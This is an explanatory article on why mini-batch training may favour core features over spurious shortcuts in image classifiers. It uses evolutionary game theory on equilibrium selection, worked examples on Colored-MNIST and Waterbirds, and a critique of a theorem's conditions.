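# Why mini-batch training can favour core features over shortcuts where full-batch training does not

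## Core features, shortcuts and two ways of computing a gradient

A neural network classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, that takes an input such as a photograph and returns a label. To train it, a program repeatedly runs the network on labelled examples, computes a loss (a number that grows as the predictions get worse) and shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Often the network can lower the loss by using more than one property of the input. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a network can learn to label cows by the animal or by the grass. Either works on most of these photographs, but relying on the grass can fail when the cow is on a beach.

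The animal is a core feature, a property of the input that always determines the correct label. The grass is a shortcut, or spurious feature, which agrees with the label on most training examples but fails when conditions change. Examples where the shortcut points to the wrong label are called conflicting examples, or minority examples, and ρ is their share of the training set.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, define these ideas precisely. Two inputs share the value of a core feature if and only if they share a label. The definition of a shortcut is comparative and depends on the model. For example, in a dataset of digits in two colours, where the digit is the core feature, a network's shortcut bias is the average of two error rates: how often it gives different labels to two images that differ only in colour class,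 and how often it gives the same label to two images that share a colour but differ in digit class. The bias is 0 for a network that uses only the digit and 1 for a network that uses only colour.

That example is Colored-MNIST, the standard toy data set of the field. It consists of handwritten digits, with 0–4 as one class and 5–9 as the other, in red or green ink that matches the class in 90% of cases. Classifying by colour therefore gives 90% accuracy, while classifying by digit gives 100%. The original version, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), had a quarter of its labels flipped at random, so the digit predicted the label only 75% of the time and colour was more accurate. A network trained on that version scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% on a test set with the colours reversed, but it had used the best predictor available, whereas with clean labels the best predictor is the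 digit.

Studies in this literature often use two more realistic data sets, Waterbirds and CelebA. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made Waterbirds for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. In its 4,795 training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. CelebA is a set of celebrity faces. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and gender is the shortcut. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

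Average accuracy hides failures on such small groups, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of label and shortcut value the model handles worst in the test set. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on mini-batches of 128 until it got at least 99.9% of every training group right. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group on Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA. The network had fitted the conflicting training images almost perfectly but still failed on many new ones, which suggests that it had memorised the training images. Small batches clearly do not prevent these failures by themselves, but whether they do better than full-batch training remains open.

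### Two updates

The gradient gᵢ(θ) of the loss on example i at parameters θ points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest. Both training methods move the parameters against an average of these gradients, and the learning rate η controls the step size.

| | Full-batch gradient descent (GD) | Mini-batch stochastic gradient descent (SGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Update | θ ← θ − η · (1/N) Σ gᵢ(θ) | θ ← θ − η · (1/B) Σ gᵢ(θ) |
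| The sum runs over | all N training examples | a random batch of B examples, new at each step |
| Updates in one pass through the data | 1 | N/B |

On average, the batch gradient equals the full gradient. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) gives a short derivation. A given example lands in the batch with probability B/N, so its expected contribution is (B/N) · (1/B) · gᵢ = gᵢ/N, the same as its contribution to the full gradient. Gradient noise is the random difference between the two gradients. Averaging B independent draws divides its variance by B. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zantedeschi and Muthuraman, 2026) gives a further factor of (1 − B/N) for batches drawn without repeats from a finite data set. At B = N the noise is then zero and SGD becomes GD.

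Suppose a fraction ρ = 5% of the examples conflict with the shortcut, as in Waterbirds, where *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) lists 56 waterbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water. If the draws are independent, a batch of B examples contains no conflicting example with probability (1 − ρ)^B. That is about 66% for a batch of 8 and about one in 500,000 for a batch of 256.

One pass through Waterbirds at batch size 8 takes about 600 steps. In about 400 of them, no bird in the batch has a background that conflicts with its label, so no image counts against using the background to predict the label. In the other 200 or so, conflicting birds make up at least an eighth of the batch, two and a half times their 5% share of the data. At batch size 256, their share rarely differs from 5% by more than three percentage points, and a batch with none would occur only once in tens of thousands of passes.

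Mini-batches don't give the conflicting examples more total weight, because each example enters the gradient sums once per pass under either method. If small batches do steer a network towards the core feature, the cause must be either the fluctuation of mini-batch gradients around their average or the larger number of updates. At the same learning rate and number of passes, SGD makes N/B times as many updates as GD, so an experimenter who doesn't account for this could mistake the effect of longer training for an effect of noise.

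### Why the shortcut comes first

Under both methods the shortcut usually has a head start. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) traces this to the first few steps of training a linear classifier. Suppose the shortcut is a single input with the value +s or −s, and it conflicts with the label in a fraction ρ of the examples. At the start all examples have about the same loss, so they contribute about equally to the gradient. The majority pushes the shortcut's weight up by (1 − ρ)s and the conflicting examples push it down by ρs. The net push is (1 − 2ρ)s, or 0.9s when 5% of the examples conflict. Later steps can in principle correct this, but by then the loss and its gradients are small, so the correction is extremely slow.

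The same factor appears in a result for very wide networks in Fazla and Hashemi's *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026). If the shortcut's strength times (1 − 2ρ) exceeds the core feature's strength, then for an initial period of training the network's expected output is right on the majority and wrong on the conflicting examples. When they trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with SGD, its response to the background alone settled much sooner than its response to the bird alone. However, Fazla and Hashemi deliberately do not define "strength" strictly, so the condition is more useful for explaining an outcome than for predicting one.

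One possible measure of a feature's strength is how much of the variance in the inputs it explains. Li and colleagues proved, for an approximation to a two-layer network at the start of training, that the directions in which the inputs vary most lie close to the directions the network learns first, provided the inputs are not too alike. In their Colored-MNIST data, colour explains 25.43% of the variance between images and digit class explains 16.61%, but colour and digit class agree 90% of the time. With balanced classes, a property that had no effect on the pixels but matched colour that often would still appear to explain about 0.8² × 25.43%, or 16.3%, of the variance. Nearly all of the digit's share is therefore variance already counted under colour, and the real imbalance is much greater than it appears from the two percentages.

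A more general account uses the neural tangent kernel, a table whose entry for each pair of examples measures how far a small training step on one moves the network's output on the other. Each entry is the inner product of the two outputs' gradients with respect to the parameters. The table can be split into separate patterns across the data, called eigenvectors or eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue. In a very wide network the table hardly changes during training, and with a squared-error loss the error along a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is the training time. If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, 63% of the second pattern's initial error remains when the first pattern's has fallen to 1%.

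Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, worked this out for linear networks on clustered data. The largest clusters supply the largest eigenvalues, and in a biased data set these clusters contain the examples that share the shortcut, so the network learns the shortcut faster. The features of large clusters also keep more influence on the output after training converges, unless the examples within each cluster vary very little, in which case cluster size no longer affects this influence.

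Lim and colleagues also found that, for a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA, a "shortcut label" lined up better with the kernel's leading patterns than the true label did. They chose the shortcut labels by hand after inspecting the network's predictions, so this is more a consistency check than a test of their theory. Their proofs also leave out batch noise and do not distinguish GD from SGD. Mini-batches do not remove the shortcut's head start. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that under SGD the shortcut comes to suppress the core feature when the spurious correlation is at its strongest.

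### Why it can stay

A network may keep relying on a shortcut that had a head start, even though the core feature alone can bring the loss to zero when labels are clean. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, use margins to explain why. The margin of an example is the model's output times the correct label (+1 or −1), so it is positive when the prediction is right and grows as the output moves further from zero in the correct direction. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, keeps falling as margins grow. On data that a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent therefore moves gradually towards the max-margin classifier, which gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights.

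The classifier can use smaller weights if it relies on the shortcut. Suppose the core feature takes the values ±1 and the shortcut ±10. A margin of 1 then requires a weight of 1 on the core feature but only 0.1 on the shortcut. The shortcut gets the conflicting examples wrong, but the classifier can correct these errors by fitting the random noise in those examples' other coordinates. With d noisy coordinates, weights that fit this noise raise the conflicting examples' margins in proportion to d, but change the other examples' margins only in proportion to √d.

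Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature when conflicting examples make up at most a tenth of the data, the shortcut's scale s is large enough and there are enough noisy coordinates. In their demonstration, they trained a linear model on 1,000 examples in 300 dimensions, with ρ = 0.1. It reached 100% training accuracy but scored under 40% on a test set where the shortcut was wrong for 90% of examples.

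The argument depends on the data. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that on a bare four-point data set, with nothing to memorise, the max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut. On real images, they attribute the use of the shortcut to the fact that fitting a few examples takes smaller weights than fitting many. A classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the shortcut for the majority and the core feature only for the exceptions.

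Researchers also disagree about how much the margin contributes to shortcut reliance. Puli and colleagues proved that in their setting, with fewer dimensions than examples, a linear classifier with equal margins on all examples uses only the core feature. Lim and colleagues found that a strong penalty on large outputs, which is one way to even out the margins, leaves the shortcut's influence in place. These results are compatible because the core feature equals the label exactly in the first setting, which makes equal margins possible, while the clusters in the second have some spread, so no linear classifier can achieve equal margins. Photographs of birds are surely closer to the second setting, so margin control looks like a partial remedy.

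A network can thus reach zero training loss in two ways, by using the core feature throughout or by using the shortcut and memorising the exceptions. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) found that networks move from simple shortcuts to more complex features as the training set grows. But Li and colleagues held the data set fixed and changed only how they computed the gradient. On a slightly noisy Colored-MNIST, full-batch training and training with batches of 128 both reached 100% training accuracy and zero training loss. The examples' gradients separated by colour after full-batch training and by digit class after mini-batch training.

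Li and colleagues look for an explanation of which feature the finished network uses in the randomness of mini-batch training, and they model the training examples as players in a game who occasionally make mistakes. The training loss can't explain the choice of feature because it is zero either way. The average gradient can't explain it either, because at a given setting of the parameters it is the same for both methods.

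## How rare mistakes select one equilibrium of a game

The game that Li and colleagues apply to training examples comes from economics, where it helps explain how a population settles on one convention when more than one is self-sustaining. The simplest version is a coordination game with two strategies, A and B. Each entry in the table below is a player's own payoff, and the same table applies to the partner.

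| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays A | 4 | 0 |
| Player plays B | 3 | 2 |

A could be a joint project that yields nothing unless both players join, and B could be ordinary work that yields something whatever the other player does. A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching alone. A player who switches alone drops from 4 to 3 if both were playing A, and from 2 to 0 if both were playing B. Both pairs are therefore equilibria, and assuming the players are rational does not determine which one they will reach.

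Everyone earns most when everyone plays A, so A is the payoff-dominant equilibrium. B is the risk-dominant equilibrium, meaning it is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to play either strategy. Against such a partner, B earns 2.5 on average and A earns 2. If a share x of the population plays A, an A-player earns 4x on average and a B-player earns 3x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + x, so A is the better reply only when x is above two thirds.

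### Counting the mistakes

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a population with a fixed number N of such players. In each period, every player first earns the average payoff from playing against everyone else, and the strategy with the higher payoff gains players. Then each player independently makes a mistake with probability ε and switches to the other strategy. Economists also call these mistakes mutations or experiments.

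Suppose N is 100 and z of the players use A. An A-player faces z − 1 other A-players and earns 4(z − 1)/99. A B-player faces z A-players and 99 − z other B-players and earns (3z + 2(99 − z))/99. A earns more when z is at least 68. Without mistakes, a population that starts with 68 or more A-players ends with everyone playing A, and any other population ends with everyone playing B. The population then stays in that state.

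Mistakes remove this dependence on the starting point, at least in the very long run, because enough of them can move the population from any state to any other. The fraction of time the population spends in each state eventually settles to a fixed value. As ε shrinks towards zero, it spends nearly all its time in a few states, which economists call stochastically stable.

Counting the mistakes needed to move between the equilibria identifies the stochastically stable states. Starting from all-A, 33 players must err in the same period to reduce the number of A-players to 67, after which the ordinary adjustment takes the population to all-B. Returning to all-A takes 68 simultaneous mistakes. When ε is small, the probability of 33 simultaneous mistakes is proportional to ε³³, and that of 68 is proportional to ε⁶⁸. In the long run the population must leave each equilibrium as often as it returns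 to it, so the ratio of time at all-B to time at all-A grows like ε³³/ε⁶⁸, or 1/ε³⁵. This ratio goes to infinity as ε goes to zero, so all-B is the only stochastically stable state.

The general proof extends this balance to any number of states using trees. Miękisz's *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* describes the method, which goes back to Freidlin and Wentzell. Each state is a point, and one of them is the root. A tree for that root gives every other state exactly one outgoing arrow, so that following the arrows always leads to the root. The weight of a tree is the product of the probabilities of its arrows. The total weight of all the trees for a root is proportional to the long-run share of time that the population spends in that state.

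An arrow that needs k mistakes has a probability of order ε^k, so for small ε the tree with the fewest mistakes outweighs all the others. Arrows that follow the ordinary adjustment need no mistakes. In the example, the best tree rooted at all-B needs only the 33 mistakes that lead out of all-A, while the best tree rooted at all-A needs 68. A tree rooted at a mixed state must lead out of both equilibria, so it always needs more mistakes than the better of these two trees.

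The same reasoning applies to every two-strategy coordination game with a large enough population. The risk-dominant strategy is the better reply when the population is evenly split, so it is also the better reply in more than half of the possible states, and leaving its equilibrium takes more mistakes than leaving the other one. The equilibrium payoffs matter only through their effect on the tipping point. If every payoff against an A-player rose by 100, each player would get 104 at all-A and still get 2 at all-B, but the tipping point would stay at two thirds and the population would still end up at B.

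The count depends on mistakes being equally likely everywhere. Suppose players are more careful when they earn 4 than when they earn 2, and err with probability ε³ at all-A but ε at all-B. Thirty-three mistakes at all-A then have a probability of order ε⁹⁹, far smaller than the ε⁶⁸ for 68 mistakes at all-B, so the population settles on A. Anyone applying the theory outside economics therefore needs a reason to think that "mistakes" occur at similar rates in both states.

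The term "stochastically stable" also has a weaker meaning. Bravo and Mertikopoulos (2014), in *On the Robustness of Learning in Games with Stochastically Perturbed Payoff Observations*, use it for states that play tends to stay near once it gets close, despite noise. All-A and all-B are both stable in this sense, because a player who switches alone from either one does strictly worse. The definition based on vanishing mistakes selects only one of them.

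### When payoffs depend on who meets whom

In the model of Mailath and colleagues, a player's payoff is an average over the whole population, as if everyone met everyone before anyone reconsidered their strategy. Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, changed only this assumption. They split the population into random pairs each period, let each pair play once, and had the players move to whichever strategy had earned more on average in that period's matches. With this change, the population selects A, the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

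Suppose 100 players all use B, and two of them switch to A by mistake. If payoffs were averaged over all possible opponents, each of the two would earn only 4/99. But with probability 1/99, random matching pairs them with each other, and both earn 4 while the 98 B-players earn 2 each. If everyone then copies the better-paid strategy, the whole population plays A in the next period. A single mistake would not be enough, because a lone A-player always meets a B-player and earns 0.

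Luck can help B-players too, but much less. The best matching for a few B-players in a population of A-players pairs each of them with an A-player, so each B-player earns 3. Most A-players still meet each other and earn 4. If k players use B, the average A-player earns 4(100 − 2k)/(100 − k) under this matching, which is below 3 only when k is at least 21.

| Fewest mistakes needed among 100 players | To leave all-A | To leave all-B |
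|---|---|---|
| Payoffs averaged over the population | 33 | 68 |
| Payoffs from one random matching | 21 | 2 |

Random matching makes both equilibria easier to leave, but especially B, where the number of mistakes needed falls from 68 to 2. The asymmetry holds for all games of this kind. Because A is an equilibrium, an A-player matched with another A-player earns more than a B-player matched with an A-player. Because A is also payoff-dominant, that A-player earns more than a B-player matched with another B-player. Two A-players who happen to be matched with each other therefore earn more than any B-player can. As the population size N grows, leaving all-B still takes two mistakes, while the number needed to leave all-A grows in proportion to N.

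Very small populations are an exception. Among four players, one B-player earns 3 while the three A-players average 2.67, so one mistake is enough to move the population away from all-A. Miękisz proved that the risk-dominant strategy is selected whenever N is below a threshold that depends on the payoffs. The threshold is 5 in this game, but other payoffs can make it arbitrarily large. With six or eight players, two mistakes suffice in either direction, so neither equilibrium is selected over the other. With ten or more players, A is selected.

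The reversal also requires the players to respond to the payoffs the strategies actually earned. If they instead chose the best reply to the whole population, a lucky meeting between two A-players would not affect their choices.

A model between these two lets the players meet m times, with new random pairs each time, before they reconsider. As m grows, luck averages out and each player's payoff approaches the population average. Robson and Vega-Redondo's result still holds for every finite m, however large, so the population selects A. It selects B only with infinitely many rounds.

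Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2009), in *Random matching in adaptive dynamics*, explain this by the order in which the number of rounds m goes to infinity and the error rate ε goes to zero. In the earlier example of two A-players among many B-players, A cannot have the better record if there are infinitely many rounds, so a jump to all-A requires an error by every player and has probability ε^N. With finite m, the jump requires only an unrepresentative set of matches. That may be extremely unlikely, but its probability does not depend on ε, so if ε goes to zero first, a jump through lucky matches eventually becomes more likely than one through N errors.

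In the example, the two A-players on the lucky route meet in any one round with probability 1/99. Over ten rounds they have to meet at least six times to beat the B-players' average, which has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. At a mistake rate of one in a hundred, this still favours A, because the population leaves all-B about once in 25 billion periods, whereas leaving all-A takes at least 21 simultaneous mistakes, which occur less than once in 10²⁰ periods. With a hundred rounds, B is favoured instead. The two A-players would then have to meet at least 51 times, which has a probability of about 1 in 10⁷³, while 33 simultaneous mistakes, enough to leave all-A without unusual luck in the matching, occur roughly once in 10⁴⁰ periods. Ellison and colleagues proved that if ε is held fixed and m grows, long-run behaviour approaches that of the model with population averages, for all but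 exceptional payoffs. Which result applies to a real population depends on the relative size of ε and 1/m, so a theorem that only takes ε to zero isn't enough to decide between them.

### How long the wait is

Stochastic stability describes what happens after unlimited time, and the wait may be far too long for the result to matter. In the model with population averages and ε at 1%, a population of 10 players that starts at all-A needs three simultaneous mistakes to leave that state, which takes about 9,000 periods on average. With 100 players, it needs 33 simultaneous mistakes, and the average wait is between 10³⁹ and 10⁴⁰ periods, more than 10²¹ times the age of the universe if each period lasts a second.

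Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, objected that when a large population mixes uniformly, its history largely determines how it plays. A group that starts at A stays there over any realistic period, even though theory gives B all the weight in the long run. Reducing ε makes the prediction sharper, but the population then takes longer to reach B.

Ellison's remedy was to have people interact only with their neighbours. Suppose the players stand in a circle and each responds to the two people beside them. A player with one A-neighbour and one B-neighbour does better by playing B. Two adjacent B-players therefore both keep playing B, and the A-players on either side of them switch to B when they get the chance. The cluster of B-players spreads around the circle, while a cluster of A-players among B-players shrinks from its edges. Because clusters of B-players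 can start anywhere, the expected wait until most players use B does not grow with the size of the population.

Real social networks also contain distant contacts, which weaken these clusters. In *Fast convergence in evolutionary models* (2016), Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof had each player respond to two neighbours and two people drawn at random. As in the example game, B is then the better reply if at least two of the four use it. They proved that if the error rate ε is above 6.5%, the population quickly reaches, and then rarely leaves, the states in which more than 1 − 1.5ε of players use B. At an error rate of 7%, this threshold is about 90%.

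More frequent errors can also shorten the wait when everyone mixes with everyone. *Fast convergence in evolutionary equilibrium selection* shows that selection is both sharp and fast if the noise is fairly small but not extremely small. In its model, players make an error less often when it would lose them more payoff. For instance, suppose the odds of choosing the better strategy are e^(3g) to 1, where g is the difference in payoff. At all-A the difference is 1 and players err 4.7% of the time. At all-B the difference is 2 and they err 0.25% of the time. With these numbers the population does not stay at all-A. Errors lower the share of A-players, which narrows the difference in payoff and so produces more errors, until the population has moved to B. This does not require a rare coincidence of errors, but errors must be frequent enough to eliminate one of the equilibria.

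Change can also be faster when a population can move in small steps between intermediate resting places, since the mistakes then need not all coincide, as Ellison (2000) showed in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution*. The two-strategy game with population averages has no such places between all-A and all-B, so this does not help there. Other games have no general guarantee of speed either. According to *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games*, the time to get close to equilibrium can grow exponentially with the population when players make errors independently, even if the payoffs are very simple.

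Interaction with neighbours and larger errors both speed up the population's move to the risk-dominant equilibrium. Random matching also speeds up change, but it favours A instead. Vega Redondo (1993), in *On the Evolution of Cooperation in General Games of Common Interest*, had already found that randomly paired players who imitate the most successful strategy reach the efficient outcome relatively fast, whatever the size of the population. In the example with 100 players and ε at 1%, the move from all-B to all-A takes a few hundred periods on average if everyone updates at once after a single round of matches.

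That speed depends on everyone updating at once. If only one player reconsiders at a time, a lucky meeting between two A-players wins over at most one more, and many more lucky pairings are needed before two thirds of the population play A. With 20 A-players among 100, at least six pairs of A-players must form for A to have the better record, and random pairing produces about two on average. Miękisz proved that when players update one at a time, for any small fixed mistake rate, a sufficiently large population spends almost all its time with nearly everyone playing B. Robson and Vega-Redondo's result still holds if the population size is fixed and mistakes become rarer, so which equilibrium a population favours depends on both its size and its mistake rate.

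## Training as a game between examples: the full-batch case

Li and colleagues apply this theory to neural networks by treating each training example as a player. An example's strategy is the direction in which it pushes the network's weights, and its payoff is the fall in its own loss. The population can settle on pushing mainly towards the core feature or mainly towards the shortcut. In full-batch training, every example contributes to every update, so payoffs are averages over the whole population, as in the model of Mailath and colleagues. In that model, the population settles on the risk-dominant equilibrium, which Li and colleagues argue is the shortcut in full-batch training.

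### The formal definitions

In this framework, a feature assigns each input one of k values, where k is the number of classes. Two inputs have the same value for a core feature exactly when they have the same label. For a noise feature, whether two inputs share a value is uncorrelated with whether they share a label.

The formal definition of a shortcut compares two features by giving each a score, S. In Colored-MNIST, the features are colour and digit class. Among all pairs of images that differ in colour but have the same digit class, S_colour is the share that get the same output from the network, minus the share that have the same label. S_digit is the same quantity for pairs that differ in digit class but have the same colour. Colour is a shortcut relative to digit class if S_colour is less than S_digit, and the shortcut bias is half the difference.

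For a network that goes only by colour, S_colour is −1 and S_digit is 1, which gives the maximum bias of 1.

Li and colleagues prove that a core feature is never a shortcut relative to another feature, whatever the network. Pairs that differ in the core feature have different labels, so the core feature's S cannot be negative. Pairs that agree in it share a label, so the other feature's S cannot be positive. They also prove that any network that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has some shortcut relative to the core feature. The proof uses the network's own output as the shortcut, so it works for almost any imperfect classifier (the exception is one that gives every input the same label). The result therefore doesn't show whether the network relies on something recognisable, such as colour.

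In their experiments, they replace the comparison of pairs with the error rate on conflicting examples. They show that this error rate equals the shortcut bias if the network makes no errors where the two features agree and the two classes are equally common, both overall and among the conflicting examples. They also say that the field lacks a unified formal definition of shortcuts, although *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) had already proposed one.

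### Separate subnetworks

The game also requires the network to have separate parts for the two features. Li and colleagues assume that every neuron is either a core neuron or a shortcut neuron. The weights that connect core neurons to each other, to the input and to the output form the core subnetwork, and the shortcut subnetwork is defined the same way. A third set of weights connects the two groups of neurons, and Li and colleagues treat its long-run effect on the output as negligible.

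Each subnetwork has some weights that recognise its feature and others that fit noise. A network that classifies by colour needs the noise weights to fit the red digits in the mostly green class, because colour cannot distinguish them from the other red digits. The model starts after early training has formed both subnetworks, so it covers which of them grows but not how they form.

To test the assumption, Li and colleagues trained a network with 32 neurons in its last hidden layer on Colored-MNIST. They froze everything below the output layer and retrained that layer with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero, once to predict the digit class and once to predict the colour. The retrained layers used only 4 of the 32 neurons, 3 for the digit and 1 for colour.

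This is weak support. It comes from one small network, and the penalty itself favours using few neurons. Even if twenty neurons carried information about colour, the retrained layer might use only the clearest one. The probe also covers only the last hidden layer, while the assumption concerns the weights in all the hidden layers.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, had earlier found a clearer split on artificial data. They trained a two-layer network of 100 neurons on strings of +1s and −1s, in which the core feature depended on some positions and a simpler shortcut depended on others. Late in training, some neurons had larger weights on the core positions and others on the shortcut positions, and almost all the shortcut neurons had weighted the shortcut positions more heavily throughout. For image networks, they retrained the last layer for each feature, much as Li and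 colleagues later did, and found very few neurons with large weights for both. But the two features occupy different positions in their strings, whereas every inked pixel of a coloured digit carries both. Their theory also assumes the split, and they call proving that the two parts stay disjoint "particularly non-trivial".

In larger networks, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several distinct concepts. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) reports that polysemanticity in an image network was markedly stronger in the fourth block of layers than in the third. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how research has shifted from single neurons to directions in the space of all neurons' activations. Two features with separate directions can still share neurons, and therefore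 weights, which the model does not allow.

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that large learning rates repeatedly reset the shortcut subnetwork. In their account, a network that relies heavily on the shortcut makes confident errors on examples that conflict with it, and these errors produce updates large enough to disrupt what the network had learned.

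### From gradients to payoffs

Li and colleagues call the gradient of an example's output f with respect to the weights the example's tangent feature. It is the direction in which f rises fastest. In the theory of Lim and colleagues, the neural tangent kernel, which is built from these gradients, stays fixed. In the game, the gradients have to change during training, because a change of gradient counts as a change of strategy.

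The model allows only two strategies. The table shows how strongly each one pushes on each subnetwork, up to a common scale.

| | Push on core subnetwork | Push on shortcut subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 1 | −γ |
| Shortcut strategy | γ | 1 |

The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the subnetworks interfere with each other. Li and colleagues assume that the two strategies are orthogonal and equally strong, and that their strength and their angle to the update stay constant during training.

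Orthogonality forces one of the two interference terms to be negative, since 1 × γ + (−γ) × 1 = 0, but it does not determine which. Li and colleagues assume that the core strategy weakens the shortcut subnetwork while the shortcut strategy strengthens the core subnetwork. This is somewhat plausible, because in the linear classifier of Nagarajan and colleagues, conflicting examples push the shortcut's weight down, whereas examples on which the features agree push both weights up. However, Li and colleagues do not derive the signs, and their conclusion depends on them.

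The loss on an example is half the squared difference between its label and its output. If the label is +1, a small update that raises the output by Δ lowers the loss by about Δ(1 − f). The payoff is therefore the product of the strategy's alignment with the update and the example's remaining error. (Examples labelled −1 work the same way with the signs reversed.)

The training intensities w1 and w2 measure how far training has moved the core and shortcut subnetworks in total, after rescaling. For an example that has always followed the core strategy, the core subnetwork adds w1 to the output and the shortcut subnetwork subtracts γw2, so the output is w1 − γw2 and the remaining error is 1 + γw2 − w1. An example that has always followed the shortcut strategy has an output of w2 + γw1 and a remaining error of 1 − w2 − γw1. When an example switches strategy, the model assigns it the output and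 error it would have if it had followed the new strategy from the start.

Multiplying these errors by the pushes in the first table gives the payoffs:

| | Update trains core subnetwork | Update trains shortcut subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Example follows core strategy | a = 1 + γw2 − w1 | b = −γa |
| Example follows shortcut strategy | c = γd | d = 1 − w2 − γw1 |

A strategy has a high payoff in this game if it still has a lot of error to remove. The core strategy's payoff a exceeds the shortcut's payoff d whenever (1 + γ)w2 is greater than (1 − γ)w1, which is always true when the shortcut subnetwork has had more training. The payoffs do not depend on ρ, the share of conflicting examples, or on the core feature always being right while the shortcut is sometimes wrong. In the model, the two features differ only in the sign of the interference.

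In the game, training the shortcut subnetwork raises the payoff to the core strategy. Qiu and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, both subnetworks contribute to every example's output, so a well-trained shortcut subnetwork removes most of the loss on the majority and leaves the core subnetwork less to learn from. Once the shortcut subnetwork predicts as well as the shortcut allows, the gradient towards the core feature shrinks to 4ρ(1 − ρ) of what it would be if the shortcut were uncorrelated with the label, or 19% at ρ = 5%.

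### A worked case

Li and colleagues begin a later simulation at w1 = 0.02 and w2 = 0.4, to represent a network that has mostly learned the shortcut. They don't give a value for γ. Suppose it is 0.5. The paper does not work through a numerical case, but its formulas give these payoffs:

- a = 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.02 = 1.18
- b = −0.5 × 1.18 = −0.59
- c = 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.295
- d = 1 − 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.59

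An example that follows the core strategy has an output of −0.18, which is on the wrong side of zero, so its loss can still fall a lot. One that follows the shortcut strategy already has an output of 0.41.

All-core and all-shortcut are both equilibria, because a is greater than c and d is greater than b. The payoff is 1.18 in all-core and 0.59 in all-shortcut, so the core strategy is payoff-dominant. If a share x of the population follows the core strategy, the expected payoff is 1.18x − 0.59(1 − x) for the core strategy and 0.295x + 0.59(1 − x) for the shortcut strategy. The two are equal at x = 4/7, so the core strategy is better only when more than about 57% of the population follows it. At an even split, the expected payoff is 0.295 for the core strategy and 0.4425 for the shortcut strategy, which makes the shortcut strategy risk-dominant.

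### The theorem and its conditions

Examples adjust their strategies and make mistakes at rate ε, like the players in the model of Mailath and colleagues. With 1,000 examples and the payoffs above, leaving all-core takes 429 simultaneous mistakes and leaving all-shortcut takes 572. As ε goes to zero, the population therefore spends nearly all its time at all-shortcut.

Li and colleagues' Theorem 11 states this result for full-batch training in general. From any starting point, the probability that no example follows the core strategy goes to 1 as training time goes to infinity and ε then goes to zero. The theorem requires that at every step w1 and w2 are non-negative and their sum is at most 1 − β, for some β between 0 and 1. It also limits the gap between w1 and w2. The game changes during training because these intensities change, but a supporting lemma extends the result to a changing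 game as long as each version favours the same state.

The limit on the gap can be checked directly from the payoffs. The shortcut is risk-dominant when c + d is greater than a + b, or equivalently when (1 + γ)d is greater than (1 − γ)a. Substituting for a and d and collecting terms gives

(1 − γ²)(w2 − w1) < 2γ(1 − w1 − w2).

Since 1 − w1 − w2 is at least β, it is enough for w2 − w1 to be less than 2γβ/(1 − γ²). The paper's proof uses this bound, but the theorem in the main text applies it to w1 − w2 instead, which does not limit how far ahead the shortcut can be. A counterexample is γ = 0.1, w1 = 0, w2 = 0.5 and β = 0.5. These values meet every condition in the main text, but the core strategy is better once it has 38% of the population, so full-batch training selects the core feature.

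The reversed sign looks like a slip. So does the last line of the proof, which assigns all the probability to all-core even though the preceding count of mistakes points to all-shortcut. Under the condition as the proof states it, the count supports the theorem.

### When full-batch training selects the core feature

Even the corrected theorem covers only some networks. The figures below come from applying the payoff formulas and are not results from the paper.

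| γ | w1 | w2 | a | d | Core share needed | Selected by full-batch training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | Shortcut |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.18 | 0.59 | 57% | Shortcut |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 49% | Core |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.06 | 0.60 | 46% | Core |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 38% | Core |

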